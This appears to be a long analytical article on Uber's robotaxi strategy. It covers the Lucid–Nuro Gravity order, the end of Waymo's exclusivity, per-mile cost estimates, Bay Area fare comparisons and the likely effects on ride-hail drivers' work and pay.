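Uber's strongest argument rests on how much demand changes over a day. Suppose a district needs 300 cars on a quiet afternoon and 1,000 on a Friday evening. A company with only robotaxis can buy 1,000 and leave 700 idle in the afternoon, or buy fewer and let people wait on Friday. Uber can run 300 robotaxis nearly all the time and use human drivers for the rest.

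Khosrowshahi said on the August call that a robotaxi on Uber often makes "mid to high 20s, low 30s" trips a day. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars make more than 500,000 trips a week, or about 18 per car per day. If the two figures are comparable, Uber keeps robotaxis much busier than Waymo does overall.

They may not be. Waymo's total includes cars that are charging, under repair or waiting to enter service, and Khosrowshahi may have been counting only active ones. He also said "often", so he may have left out the weaker cities. Trip lengths may also differ between cities, and a car can make more short trips in a day.

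Khosrowshahi's range can be checked roughly against the Phoenix programme, which Waymo said completed hundreds of thousands of trips. If 13 cars ran for two and a half years, 200,000 trips would be about 17 a day per car, and 300,000 would be about 25. His range is therefore plausible for a good fleet, but the public Phoenix numbers are too vague to confirm it.

If Uber does keep cars busier, robotaxi companies have a reason to list with it. In its August remarks, Uber predicted that some developers would have their own apps and also list on Uber to keep their fleets busy. But this doesn't explain why Uber should own the cars, since it could send the same passengers to a Waymo in Austin without spending anything on the vehicle.

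For Uber, buying cars is partly the cost of creating a competitor to Waymo. Waymo can buy its own cars with Alphabet's backing, but Lucid is short of cash and Nuro sells software. Without a large buyer, Uber would probably have no Gravity robotaxis to list.

### Several suppliers are safer than one

After Waymo's notice, Khosrowshahi called it "a very, very important partner" but said Uber didn't want to depend on any single company. He compared driving systems to AI models. A few years ago many people expected one model to dominate, he said, but there are now several good ones, some of them open for anyone to use. If driving systems develop the same way, Uber can choose among them and no supplier can charge too much.

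But robotaxi software is much harder to swap than a language model, which an app developer can often replace in an afternoon. Changing the self-driving software in a Gravity takes new integration, testing and permits. Khosrowshahi accepts part of this, describing self-driving cars as physical, regulated systems that companies have to launch city by city.

Uber also needs more than one supplier in the same city. If a software fault forced Nuro to stop its Bay Area fleet, Uber couldn't use Wayve's cars in London to serve riders there. Uber's Bay Area robotaxi business will depend on Nuro when the Gravity service opens. This may be temporary, since Khosrowshahi expects cars with Nvidia's software in San Francisco in 2027 and Rivian's in 2028.

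Some of the suppliers also overlap, since Nuro's cars and the Nvidia cars both depend on Nvidia's chips. Each extra supplier makes a depot more expensive to run because it brings its own spare parts, training and remote operators.

The comparison also depends on other driving systems catching up with Waymo's. That is a reasonable expectation given how quickly the field is moving, but it hasn't happened yet. Transport Topics reported in June that Uber's executives said most of its partnerships wouldn't start or reach a large scale for at least a few more years.

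### The capital cost

In August Uber said it expected to commit more than $10 billion over the coming years to vehicles, shares in its partners, and infrastructure such as depots. Khosrowshahi suggested that a Lucid robotaxi could cost $70,000 to $80,000, though he didn't specify the model. At that price, the 35,000 cars in Uber's minimum order would cost about $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion.

Uber can afford to buy its own robotaxis. In the 12 months to June, it generated $10.1 billion of free cash flow, the money left after running and investing in the business. Robotaxis aren't the only demand on that money, because Uber is also buying the delivery company Delivery Hero and wants to keep buying back its own shares.

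A bigger concern is that Uber could misjudge demand. When fewer people want rides, Uber's human drivers bear most of the loss, but Uber would bear it if it owned the fleet. Newer robotaxis could also reduce the value of the cars Uber buys, and Waymo is already introducing a cheaper vehicle, the Ojai.

Uber plans to reduce this risk by bringing in outside investors. Krishnamurthy said the company was working with them on ways to finance fleets, so that "it's not just Uber's balance sheet". If investors bought most of the cars and Uber only managed them, Uber would return to something like its old business. But investors will want a good return or a guarantee, and a guarantee would leave much of the risk with Uber.

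Krishnamurthy also said that for each dollar Uber has invested, its partners have raised another $2.50 from other investors. That is encouraging, though some of them might have invested even if Uber had not.

Uber's investors remain doubtful. Its shares fell more than 4% on the day of Waymo's notice, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*, and as much as 6% after the August results. The Next Web's *Uber says it's building "the world's largest platform for autonomous vehicles"* describes Uber's plan as an attempt to own the robotaxi era "without building the cars".

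They fear that Waymo will take Uber's customers. Uber replies that its market share in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, where robotaxis are most established, is higher than a year ago. This is evidence against a sudden collapse, but Uber also used savings on insurance to cut prices more in Los Angeles and San Francisco than in most of the country. Those cuts may partly explain how it has held off Waymo, and Uber can't keep lowering prices indefinitely.

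### Zoox, Rivian and Uber's other partners

Uber said in August that partners had committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network, which does not mean Uber has ordered that many. At $75,000 each, they would cost $9 billion, nearly all of the $10 billion that also has to cover depots and shares. Unless Uber spends much more, other companies will have to own some of the cars.

| Partner | What it has agreed or announced | Type of deal | Position in early December 2026 |
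|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid and Nuro | At least 35,000 cars | Purchase, with conditions | Driverless tests |
| Waymo | Cars in Austin and Atlanta | Listing | Carrying passengers |
| Zoox | Cars in Las Vegas | Listing | Carrying passengers since November |
| Rivian | Up to 50,000 cars | Plan | San Francisco and Miami expected in 2028 |
| Stellantis and Nvidia | An initial 5,000 cars | Plan | No launch yet |
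| Nvidia's wider programme | 28 cities by 2028 | Plan | Los Angeles and San Francisco expected in 2027 |

Uber lists Zoox's rides rather than buying its cars because Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, makes its own vehicle and software and has its own app. Maxwell reports that the rides appeared on Uber in Las Vegas in mid-November. The deal gives Uber another supplier at little cost, but Zoox could leave, as Waymo did, once it has enough riders. Uber would lose much less money if that happened than if it had bought the cars.

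Uber and Rivian announced a deal in March 2026 that Maxwell writes "could eventually" put up to 50,000 robotaxis on Uber's app. That number is a maximum and shouldn't be added to the 35,000 Lucid cars as if both were firm. Khosrowshahi described Rivian as supplying both the car and the software, with cheap parts. Having one supplier for both would make it easier to tell who is responsible for a fault, but if Rivian ran into difficulty, Uber could lose a carmaker and a software supplier together.

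Uber's plan with Stellantis and Nvidia dates from 2025, when PYMNTS's *Uber Looks to AI and Autonomous Vehicles to Drive Next-Gen Growth* (2025) covered Uber's autonomous programmes. Stellantis would build the cars and Nvidia would supply the driving software, a split similar to the one between Lucid and Nuro.

Khosrowshahi's list of launches for the rest of 2026 also included Wayve in London and Tokyo, Baidu in London, and Pony and Verne in Zagreb. He gave places and dates but didn't say who would own the cars. Uber offered robotaxis in seven cities in August and was aiming for as many as 15 by the end of the year. The Bay Area launch with Lucid and Nuro was on the list but has since slipped to 2027.

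The near-term numbers are much smaller than 120,000. In November Uber announced plans for more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). At 28 trips a day each, 2,000 cars would make about 392,000 trips a week. That is fewer than Waymo makes now, and a little over 0.1% of the roughly 300 million trips Uber handles each week, including deliveries.

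Waymo is the only one of these partners with a large driverless service in the United States, so its notice is a serious loss for Uber, even though the cars will stay until at least May 2028. Uber has about 17 months to get other robotaxis working well in Austin and Atlanta before the contract ends, but the exclusivity may keep them out of those cities until January 2028.

### Whether the Gravity is Uber's "own" robotaxi

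The Gravity programme depends on two outside partners every day, although Engadget's *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix* suggested after the Phoenix split that Uber might rely on "its own robotaxis" rather than on outside partnerships.

Uber will sell rides in the robotaxis and may own them, much as an airline sells seats on planes it may own or lease. Passengers call a plane the airline's own even if Boeing or Airbus built it and a leasing company holds the title. But an airline normally employs its pilots and is responsible for how they fly, whereas Nuro supplies the system that drives the robotaxis.

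Uber will probably have more control over the Gravity than over any robotaxi it has offered since 2020. It designed the passenger screens and will choose which rider gets the car. Neither Lucid nor Nuro can move cars that Uber owns to a rival's app, as Waymo can with its own. Bloomberg was right to describe the Bay Area plan as putting Uber in direct competition with Waymo.

But Uber still needs Nuro to show that the car is ready to drive in San Francisco and to teach it to handle a new kind of roadworks. Lucid is responsible for recalls. If a fleet operator buys the car, Uber won't own it.

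"Uber-owned robotaxi" is accurate for the cars Uber buys, and "Uber's robotaxi service" is accurate for all the cars, whoever buys them. "Uber's own robotaxi" suggests that Uber has resumed developing self-driving technology, which it stopped doing in 2020.

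## What a ride costs without a driver

At CES the companies promoted the Gravity as the most luxurious robotaxi and as a step towards affordable rides. Those claims conflict only if the car makes up a large part of the cost of a ride. It probably makes up about a quarter of the cost of running the service.

### The cost of the car

Durán's *Uber signs multibillion-dollar deal for 20,000 robotaxis and 5% stake in Lucid* cites a *Financial Times* estimate that Uber's first order of 20,000 Gravitys was worth roughly $2 billion, including Nuro's sensor kit. That is about $100,000 a car, which is more than Khosrowshahi's range of $70,000 to $80,000.

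Suppose a $100,000 robotaxi drives 60,000 miles a year for five years and is then worth nothing. If it carries paying passengers for 60% of those 300,000 miles, or 180,000 miles, the car costs about $0.56 per paid mile. The table shows the cost per paid mile for other car prices and for a car that is empty more often.

| Price of the car | 60% of miles paid | 40% of miles paid |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0.56 | $0.83 |
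| $75,000 | $0.42 | $0.63 |
| $60,000 | $0.33 | $0.50 |

A $75,000 car that carries paying riders for 40% of its miles costs more per paid mile than a $100,000 car that carries them for 60%. Uber could therefore negotiate a big discount from Lucid and lose all the savings by sending cars on long empty drives.

Waymo's record suggests that 60% is slightly optimistic. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had a passenger on board for 53.6% of the 86 million miles the company reported to the CPUC from August 2023 to December 2025. The share was only 36% in the first month of paid service, so 40% is a reasonable guess for the Gravity's first months. Waymo's share levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025.

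Human drivers may waste fewer miles than robotaxis. Streetsblog (2026) reports that a Waymo in California drives 0.71 empty miles for each paid one, while Uber and Lyft cars in New York drive 0.49. That means about 58% of the Waymo's miles are paid, compared with 67% for the Uber and Lyft cars. But New York is unusually dense, so its drivers don't have to go far for the next passenger. Streetsblog's *Why, Robot* (2026) quotes a transport expert who complained that industry insiders had promised "very low levels" of empty driving.

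A Gravity might also fall short of the assumed 60,000 miles a year. At the end of 2025, Waymo's California cars drove about 2.8 empty miles and 3.6 paid miles per trip, judging by Abdelhalim's figures. At 6.4 miles a trip, a Gravity would need about 26 trips a day to reach 60,000 miles, which is within the range Khosrowshahi says robotaxis often achieve on Uber. At 18 trips a day, roughly the average for Waymo's whole fleet, it would drive 42,000 miles a year. If Uber still retired it after five years, the car would cost $0.79 per paid mile instead of $0.56. If Uber kept it for 300,000 miles, the cost would stay at $0.56, but the car would be seven years old and might look dated.

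### The costs that replace a driver

Without a driver, Uber or a fleet operator has to pay for the car, its upkeep and its parking. Khosrowshahi told analysts in August that a great driving system is only one part of a successful autonomous business, along with others such as dispatch, The Next Web reported.

On that call, Uber's executives gave a price for the car but no figures for insurance, cleaning, depots, remote staff or software fees. Apart from the car's price, the figures below are therefore assumptions to give a rough idea of scale.

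| Cost | Per car, per year | Per paid mile at 60% | Per paid mile at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and sensors, at $100,000 | $20,000 | $0.56 | $0.83 |
| Interest on a five-year loan at 8% | $4,300 | $0.12 | $0.18 |
| Electricity at 25 cents a kWh | $6,800 | $0.19 | $0.28 |
| Remote staff | $7,000 | $0.19 | $0.29 |
| Insurance | $10,000 | $0.28 | $0.42 |
| Cleaning, at about $20 a day | $7,200 | $0.20 | $0.30 |
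| Repairs, tyres and depot space | $12,000 | $0.33 | $0.50 |
| Nuro's software fee | $15,000 | $0.42 | $0.63 |
| Total | $82,300 | $2.29 | $3.43 |

The electricity figure is based on an assumed 0.45 kWh a mile. About 0.28 kWh of that moves the car, based on the official range of the three-row Grand Touring. The rest powers the computer, sensors and air conditioning, assuming they draw a combined 2 kilowatts and the car averages 12 mph.

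Remote staff could cost far more than the table shows. The $7,000 figure is based on 20 people on duty around the clock for 1,000 cars, at $40 an hour each. If one person could look after only three cars, the cost would rise to about $117,000 a car each year, or $3.24 per paid mile, and Uber would save money by hiring drivers. Remote staff could also cost more per car in a small fleet. If a remote centre needed at least five people on duty at all times, they would cost $17,500 a year per car for a fleet of 100, compared with $1,750 for a fleet of 1,000.

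The software fee is the hardest cost to estimate. WardsAuto reports that Lucid is considering a subscription of up to $199 a month for private owners who want automated driving at Level 3 or higher. If Nuro charged Uber $199 a month per car, Uber would pay about 7 cents per paid mile. Nuro will presumably charge much more, because a robotaxi covers far more miles than a private car and Nuro has to pay for permits and a safety case as well as engineers. Competition could hold the fee down, since Nvidia released its Alpamayo driving model for others to use shortly before Uber's August call.

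Insurance could become an advantage. The first policies may be expensive, but insurers would have good reason to charge less if the Gravity matched Waymo's record on injury crashes.

### A driver's pay per mile

California's minimum pay for ride-hail drivers gives a rough idea of what Uber would save without them. Under Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, drivers must earn at least 120% of the local minimum wage for the time between accepting a ride and dropping off the passenger, plus about 35 cents a mile. In San Francisco, the hourly part is roughly $23.

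A 3.6-mile ride at 12 mph lasts 18 minutes. If the pickup adds five minutes and one mile, the driver must get about $8.80 for the time and $1.60 for the miles. The total is $10.40, or $2.90 for each mile with a passenger. Many drivers will earn more than this minimum, but they have to pay for their cars out of their earnings.

Uber already insures trips with human drivers, so the fairest comparison leaves insurance out of the robotaxi's costs. Without insurance, the robotaxi costs $2.01 per paid mile if 60% of its miles are paid and $3.01 if 40% are. On these assumptions, it is clearly cheaper than a driver at 60% and slightly more expensive at 40%. The two would cost the same at about 42%.

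The difference comes partly from who pays for waiting. The legal minimum for drivers doesn't cover time parked between rides, but a robotaxi's loan, insurance and depot rent continue while it waits. According to Abdelhalim, Waymo's cars were still waiting about 18 minutes between trips at the end of 2025.

### Fares in the Bay Area

The most useful fare comparisons come from Obi, which runs an app for comparing ride prices. In the table, the average fares come from Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* and the Tesla median from TaxiPoint. The last column shows how much average fares in San Francisco rose from December to the period between March 1 and April 14, 2026, according to Obi (2026).

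| Service | April 2025 | November 27, 2025 to January 1, 2026 | Rise by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | 18% |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | 5% |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | 12% |
| Tesla | Not included | $7.39 (median) | 41% |

Waymo's average fare was $4.85 higher than Uber's in April 2025, and the difference was down to $2.22 over the winter. If the spring increases apply to the winter averages, a Waymo costs about $23.20 and an Uber about $18.30, which widens the difference again to $4.90.

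Some of that change may come from how the data was collected. Traders Union describes the winter data as simulated ride requests, while Obi took its spring data from its users' searches. Obi also says that Uber and Lyft's average price per mile fell slightly because they carry more of the long rides. Still, the latest figures don't show that removing the driver has made rides cheap, since Waymo's driverless rides cost more than Uber's.

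Waymo's fares may reflect strong demand rather than higher costs. A company with a limited number of cars will charge what riders are willing to pay, and some people clearly like travelling without a driver.

Obi (2026) put Tesla's fares in January at $1.99 a kilometre, or $3.20 a mile, less than half what its rivals charged. But Tesla's Bay Area cars still have a safety driver. A car that averages 12 mph with 60% of its miles paid would cover 7.2 paid miles and take in about $23 an hour. That might cover the safety driver's pay, but would leave nothing for the car. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) raises the possibility that Tesla's cars are cheaper to run because they have fewer sensors, as Musk says, but even if the car cost nothing, there would be no profit after paying the driver.

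Tesla's prices are poor evidence of what a driverless ride costs. Obi's chief executive, Ashwini Anburajan, said Tesla had set them "to attract riders, not maximize revenue". They still matter to Uber, because riders can choose the cheaper app even if its operator is losing money. Tesla was a small competitor during the winter study, with about 156 cars compared with Waymo's roughly 1,000.

### Whether a luxury car can offer cheap rides

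If passengers pay for 60% of the miles driven, replacing the $100,000 Gravity with a $60,000 car would save about 27 cents per paid mile, including interest, or about $1 on a 3.6-mile ride. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* puts Baidu's RT6 robotaxi at $28,000 to $30,000 and Waymo's target at under $50,000. Even a car at Baidu's price would save only about $1.70 a ride, or a tenth of Uber's average winter fare.

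The Gravity could be both luxurious and somewhat cheaper to ride in than today's Uber. If passengers pay for 60% of its miles, the robotaxi in the example costs about $3.20 less per ride than a driver on minimum pay, but at 40% there would be no saving. If Uber passed on the full $3.20, a $17.47 ride would cost about $14.30, though Uber has no obligation to pass on any of it.

Uber could instead treat the Gravity as a premium service and charge as much as Waymo or more. This may well be the better business decision, since the car is roomy and Uber will have few of them at first. But then "affordable" could only mean cheaper than hiring a luxury car with a driver.

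Much of the Gravity's space will also go unused. Waymo carried an average of 1.4 passengers per trip in California, and the Gravity has room for six. A group of six could save money by taking one Gravity instead of two ordinary cars if Uber raises its current limit of three riders, but a smaller car would be enough for everyone else.

### Why the midsize car should help

When Uber added Lucid's midsize model to its order, Khosrowshahi said it "creates an even clearer path to stronger unit economics" (the revenue and costs of a single ride or car). Lucid (2026) plans a starting price below $50,000 for the ordinary version. With an assumed $10,000 of self-driving hardware, the robotaxi would cost about $60,000, the lowest price in the first table.

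The car should also use less electricity than competing cars, since Lucid expects a similar range from a smaller battery. But if the car needed 20% less energy to move, electricity would cost only about 2 cents less per paid mile, because the computer and air conditioning would use as much as before.

The cheaper car would cut the example's total yearly cost by about 12%. Uber would still need people to clean it and respond when it needs help, and Nuro would still charge for the software. Lucid has also shown Lunar, a two-seat robotaxi concept on the same midsize platform, according to WardsAuto. Two seats would be enough for many of Waymo's trips, but Uber's order doesn't depend on Lunar.

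The midsize robotaxi isn't due until late 2028, so the business has to rely on the Gravity until then. The $50,000 figure is a plan, and it applies only to the cheapest version of a car that Lucid hasn't started selling.

### When robotaxis might make money

Uber hasn't promised a year in which autonomous vehicles will become profitable. In August 2025, Dafinchi, which publishes automated summaries of company calls, recorded that management considered them unprofitable but expected this to change as the economics improved. Kumaresan (2025) reported in *Uber CEO Hints At More Robotaxi Partnerships And Strong Investor Demand* that Khosrowshahi said at the time outside money would follow once Uber could "prove out the revenue model", by which he meant show how much a car could earn in a day.

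That November, Uber's then finance chief, Prashant Mahendra-Rajah, said the company would "lean in with our balance sheet early on" to establish the economics of its fleets, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*. In August 2026 an analyst asked how the planned $10 billion of spending would affect margins. Uber's new finance chief, Krishnamurthy, replied that the spending would affect profits and that Uber would quantify the effect closer to deployment.

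The example shows why Uber is optimistic. If 60% of its miles were paid, the car would complete about 10,000 rides a year, taking in $175,000 at Uber's average winter fare and costing $82,300 to run. The difference also has to cover taxes, customer support, card fees and promotions, but it leaves a lot of room for error in the assumed costs.

Sceptics doubt that fares or demand will stay that high. If competition pushed Uber's fares down to Tesla's $3.20 a mile, the same car would take in about $115,000. If, in addition, only 40% of its miles were paid, it would take in $77,000, less than it costs to run. Khosrowshahi also concedes that autonomous vehicles are still somewhat slower than human drivers, and a slower car completes fewer rides in a day.

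Szumski (2026), an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, notes in *Uber Earnings* that driver shortages abroad could force Uber to add autonomous vehicles faster instead of "on an as-needed basis", and that this faster expansion might hurt its unit economics. Szumski would prefer that Uber use partners' cars, but thinks Waymo's tendency to enter new cities alone makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance its own.

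This worry seems justified for the first year or two. Uber expected to have only 700 autonomous vehicles on its app by the end of 2026, spread across many cities and several suppliers, and each small fleet needs its own depot and support staff. Uber will probably lose money on the first Gravitys even if the service is popular. A better test will come when Uber has several hundred Gravitys in one city and can publish how many of their miles are driven with paying passengers.

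## What the robotaxi could mean for ride-hail drivers

Drivers' groups said very little about the Gravity when the companies unveiled it. Four days later, on January 9, 2026, about two dozen Uber and Lyft drivers and supporters protested against Waymo outside the CPUC's offices in San Francisco. According to TTNews' *Lyft, Uber Drivers Protest Waymo Robotaxis in San Francisco*, they complained about cars that had blocked traffic and killed pets. Joseph Augusto, who drives for both apps, objected that robotaxi companies don't have to meet the same standards as drivers. A few months earlier, police in nearby San Bruno couldn't ticket a Waymo for an illegal U-turn because nobody was driving it.

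Most of what drivers and unions said later in the year was also about Waymo or robotaxis in general, so it applies to the Gravity only as far as the services are alike. On March 2, drivers rallied in San Francisco with firefighters, city workers and the Teamsters, a union with many freight and delivery members. SEIU 1021's *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight, delivery, and San Francisco city* lists their demands, which were mostly about safety and emergencies after Waymo's cars stalled in a power cut the previous December. The Teamsters (2026) also raised jobs, calling for "good jobs and safe streets". Emphasizing safety makes tactical sense because the state's permits depend much more on safety than on employment.

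The robotaxi carried no passengers until April, when Uber employees took the first rides. Uber made its fullest statement about drivers in its May policy paper on autonomy, where it wrote that the technology "could also mean less work for many drivers over the long run".

Drivers seem divided. In an informal YouTube poll with more than 1,000 votes, about a third of respondents said they were worried, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. People chose whether to vote, so the poll is a poor guide to drivers as a whole.

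Drivers who are worried about robotaxis argue that the vehicles will become common enough to carry a large share of a city's rides, that many of those rides would otherwise have gone to drivers, and that the drivers who lose them won't find comparable work. Any of these claims could be false, in which case the harm would be much smaller.

### Whether robotaxis will become common

Robotaxis already compete with ride-hail drivers in a few cities. In August, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported estimates by the data firm YipitData that robotaxis accounted for 15% of the value of ride bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. Their share of trips is probably a little smaller, because a Waymo ride costs more than an Uber.

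The best counterargument is that these cities are unusual. At the end of 2025, the world had only about 8,000 commercial robotaxis, in roughly 20 cities, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). Uber says it serves 8,000 American cities where robotaxis probably won't be workable in the foreseeable future. Quartz cites an S&P Global forecast that autonomous vehicles will provide about 10% of American ride-hail trips by 2030 and won't provide as many as human drivers until around 2041.

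University of Maryland researchers also found that platforms with human drivers are still more profitable and adaptable than robotaxi operators (Maryland Smith Research, *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis*, 2026). That could slow the growth of robotaxis, but Waymo is still expanding quickly, and its parent company, Alphabet, can afford to wait for profits.

So drivers in small towns have little to fear this decade. The claim is already true for drivers in San Francisco, where the Gravity will add to the number of robotaxis.

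### Whether robotaxis take trips from drivers

Robotaxis could attract people who would otherwise have walked, driven or stayed at home. If every robotaxi trip were new, drivers would lose nothing.

If robotaxis reach 15% of a market, the whole market has to grow by about 18% for drivers' business to stay the same size, because 85% of 118 is roughly 100. If the market grows by only 10%, drivers' business shrinks by 6.5%. If the market would have grown without robotaxis, drivers have lost some of that growth even if their total business hasn't fallen.

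It's hard to tell from drivers' earnings how many trips they have lost to robotaxis, because other changes can have the same effect. For example, if people in a city take 100,000 trips a day and drivers spend 50,000 hours online, drivers average two trips an hour. If robotaxis take 5,000 of those trips, the average falls to 1.9. It would also fall to about 1.9 without robotaxis if drivers spent 5% more hours online, or if a weak economy cut demand by 5%. Earnings also depend on how much Uber and Lyft pay drivers per trip, which the companies can change.

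Most of the public evidence comes from Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings. The table shows its figures for July 2024 to July 2025, as The Rideshare Guy reported them.

| Area | Change in hourly pay | Change in share of time with a passenger |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −3.1% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −8.6% |
| Austin | −5.3% | +1.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | +1.4% |
| United States | +1.0% | −2.9% |

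Drivers' hourly pay fell in all four robotaxi cities while it rose slightly across the country. In Austin and Phoenix, something other than robotaxis probably lowered pay, such as smaller payments per trip or fewer incentives. If robotaxis had been taking trips from drivers there, drivers should have spent more time waiting, but they spent less. Austin also had only about 100 Waymos at the time, which seems too few to cut pay across the metropolitan area by 5%.

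The drivers' account fits Los Angeles much better than San Francisco. The share of drivers' time spent with a passenger fell about three times as much in Los Angeles as it did nationally, while the change in San Francisco was close to the national one.

Some Austin drivers told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had dropped 30% to 40% since Waymo arrived. Their accounts could be true even though average earnings fell much less, since a driver who worked mainly in the districts where Waymo operates would lose far more than one in the outer suburbs. But drivers who have lost a lot are more likely to talk about it.

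Gridwise later found that drivers in five robotaxi areas completed 5.3% fewer trips an hour in the last quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024, Quartz reports. The nationwide fall was 2.6%. If the whole difference came from robotaxis, a driver who used to make 60 trips a week would have lost between one and two of them. The share of time drivers spent with a passenger fell by nearly the same amount, 2.5% in the robotaxi areas and 2.1% nationwide.

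The newest figures, which cover the two years to the second quarter of 2026, come from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. San Francisco drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16% over that period. The median rider there still paid $16.95, but the median fee that the ride-hail companies kept fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Across the five robotaxi areas, average bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, while another kind of incentive payment fell from $0.41 to $0.18.

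One possible explanation is that competition from Waymo has helped drivers. If Uber and Lyft can't raise fares without losing riders, and need enough drivers to keep waits short, they may have to accept a smaller share of each fare. That would benefit drivers, but any further gain would be limited to the remaining $1.64 fee.

The 16% could also come from a change in who is driving. Suppose three people earn $3,000, $6,000 and $12,000 in a quarter, an average of $7,000. If the lowest earner quits because there are too few trips, the average rises to $9,000, even though neither of the others earns more. Earnings per quarter also depend on how many hours people work.

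Los Angeles again looks worse for drivers. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reported in October that drivers there had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise. The companies' fee rate fell only 3.3% in Los Angeles, compared with 46% in San Francisco, so lower fees helped Los Angeles drivers much less.

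Gridwise says its newest comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other market factors. A better study would compare neighbourhoods just inside and just outside Waymo's service area, before and after it opened. It would still miss some of the effect, because drivers who lose trips inside the area can move outside it and compete with drivers there. Uber and Lyft have the trip records for such a study, and Uber says it plans to support independent research.

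Uber reported, without publishing the underlying data, that drivers' hourly earnings and the share of their time with passengers both fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2025. This fits Gridwise's figures for the year to July, but Uber has a reason to emphasise it, because Waymo offers rides in those cities only through its own app.

Economic theory also supports the worry. A working paper by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin suggests that a badly managed transition could bring both poorer service for riders and lower income for drivers, according to UCLA Anderson Review. If robotaxis take the best trips, some drivers will stop working, so riders whom the robotaxis can't serve will wait longer.

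On this evidence, robotaxis have probably taken some work from drivers in Los Angeles. In the other cities, the effect has been either small or too hard to separate from changes in pay and fees to measure. None of these cities had Lucid Gravity robotaxis, and robotaxis carried less than half of the rides in each, so the figures can't show what will happen if fleets become several times larger.

### How many drivers one Gravity could replace

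Uber estimates that in California, one robotaxi does the work of about four drivers. The short hours most drivers work help explain that ratio. Globally, 61% of Uber's drivers and couriers use the app for less than 20 hours a week, and 85% use it for less than 40.

With five minutes to reach the passenger and seven minutes of waiting, the 18-minute ride from the earlier cost example takes a driver half an hour. As a rough check, the table uses that time to show how many driver-hours a robotaxi would replace in a week at 18 trips a day, roughly Waymo's average, and at 26, the pace needed to drive 60,000 miles a year.

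| Robotaxi's trips per day | If drivers would have made every trip | If half the trips are new |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 63 hours | 32 hours |
| 26 | 91 hours | 46 hours |

If drivers average 20 hours a week and none of the robotaxi trips are new, each robotaxi replaces 3.2 to 4.6 drivers, so Uber's figure of four is reasonable. If half the trips are new, the range is about 1.6 to 2.3. For people who drive 40 hours a week, these numbers are half as large.

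Uber had about 8.8 million drivers in the second quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, though that number probably includes couriers. Uber has committed to at least 35,000 cars, according to Lucid (2026), or about one for every 250 drivers. If each car did the work of four drivers, 35,000 cars would replace the work of 140,000 people, or 1.6% of the total.

That is 17,500 drivers a year if spread evenly over the roughly eight years of the contracts. Many drivers quit within their first year, so Uber could reduce its driver numbers by that much without forcing anyone off the app. Fewer people would sign up, or each driver would get slightly fewer trips.

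The cars won't be spread evenly around the world. If Uber put 5,000 of them in the Bay Area, they would do the work of about 20,000 part-time drivers. A first fleet of 100 Gravitys would replace about 400, and most drivers in the region might never notice. The 35,000 Lucids are only part of the total, since Uber's other partners and its competitors are adding robotaxis too.

Atlanta shows why a small fleet can cause anger without having much effect on the average driver. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members report lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo arrived in June 2025. Landymore (2026) notes in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* that the union has no hard data, only widespread complaints and drivers' screenshots of their earnings. According to the same article, Waymo had driven more than 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta by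 late August 2026. If each trip took 6.4 miles of driving, as in California, Waymo averaged about 2,000 trips a day. That is the work of roughly 350 part-time drivers, or more by the end of the period if the fleet was growing. The loss is serious for drivers who relied on the busiest districts, but it is unlikely to have greatly reduced pay across the metropolitan area.

### What drivers would do instead

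Average earnings suggest that ride-hailing is a second income for many people. In the second quarter of 2025, Uber paid out $20.8 billion, including tips, to 8.8 million people, or about $180 a week each. Losing a tenth of that would hurt, but it would be different from losing a full-time job.

The average doesn't show how much some drivers depend on this work. Suppose the 61% of drivers who work under 20 hours a week average 8 hours, the next 24% average 28, and the remaining 15% average 48. The last group would then account for 38% of all hours worked. These drivers have the most to lose from robotaxis that run day and night, and some will also have car loans to repay.

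Robotaxi fleets still need people to clean, charge and repair the cars, rescue any that get stuck and answer calls from passengers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that former Lyft drivers have taken jobs cleaning and servicing Waymo's cars.

Robotaxis won't create enough remote-support and maintenance jobs to make up for the driving work they replace. If 1,000 robotaxis needed 20 remote staff on duty around the clock, and each car needed an hour and a half of cleaning, charging and repair a day, they would create about 13,900 hours of work a week, or roughly 350 full-time jobs. The same cars could replace 63,000 to 91,000 driver-hours a week, so the new work would replace only 15% to 22% of the lost hours. Uber agrees that such roles are "unlikely to absorb the majority of affected drivers".

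The new jobs are also less flexible. A parent can drive for two hours during the school day and stop whenever the school calls, but a depot worker has to stay for the whole night shift. For others, a depot job with steady wages and no car to maintain could be an improvement, depending on what the fleet operator pays.

The Rideshare Guy expects some drivers to switch to delivering food. But if thousands switched in one city, they would lower the earnings of the couriers already there.

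### Uber's case for a mixed network

Uber wants drivers and robotaxis to share its app, an arrangement it calls a hybrid network. According to Axios, Uber favours a long transition, with both on the platform "for many years". Uber hasn't said how many years, or promised drivers a minimum number of trips.

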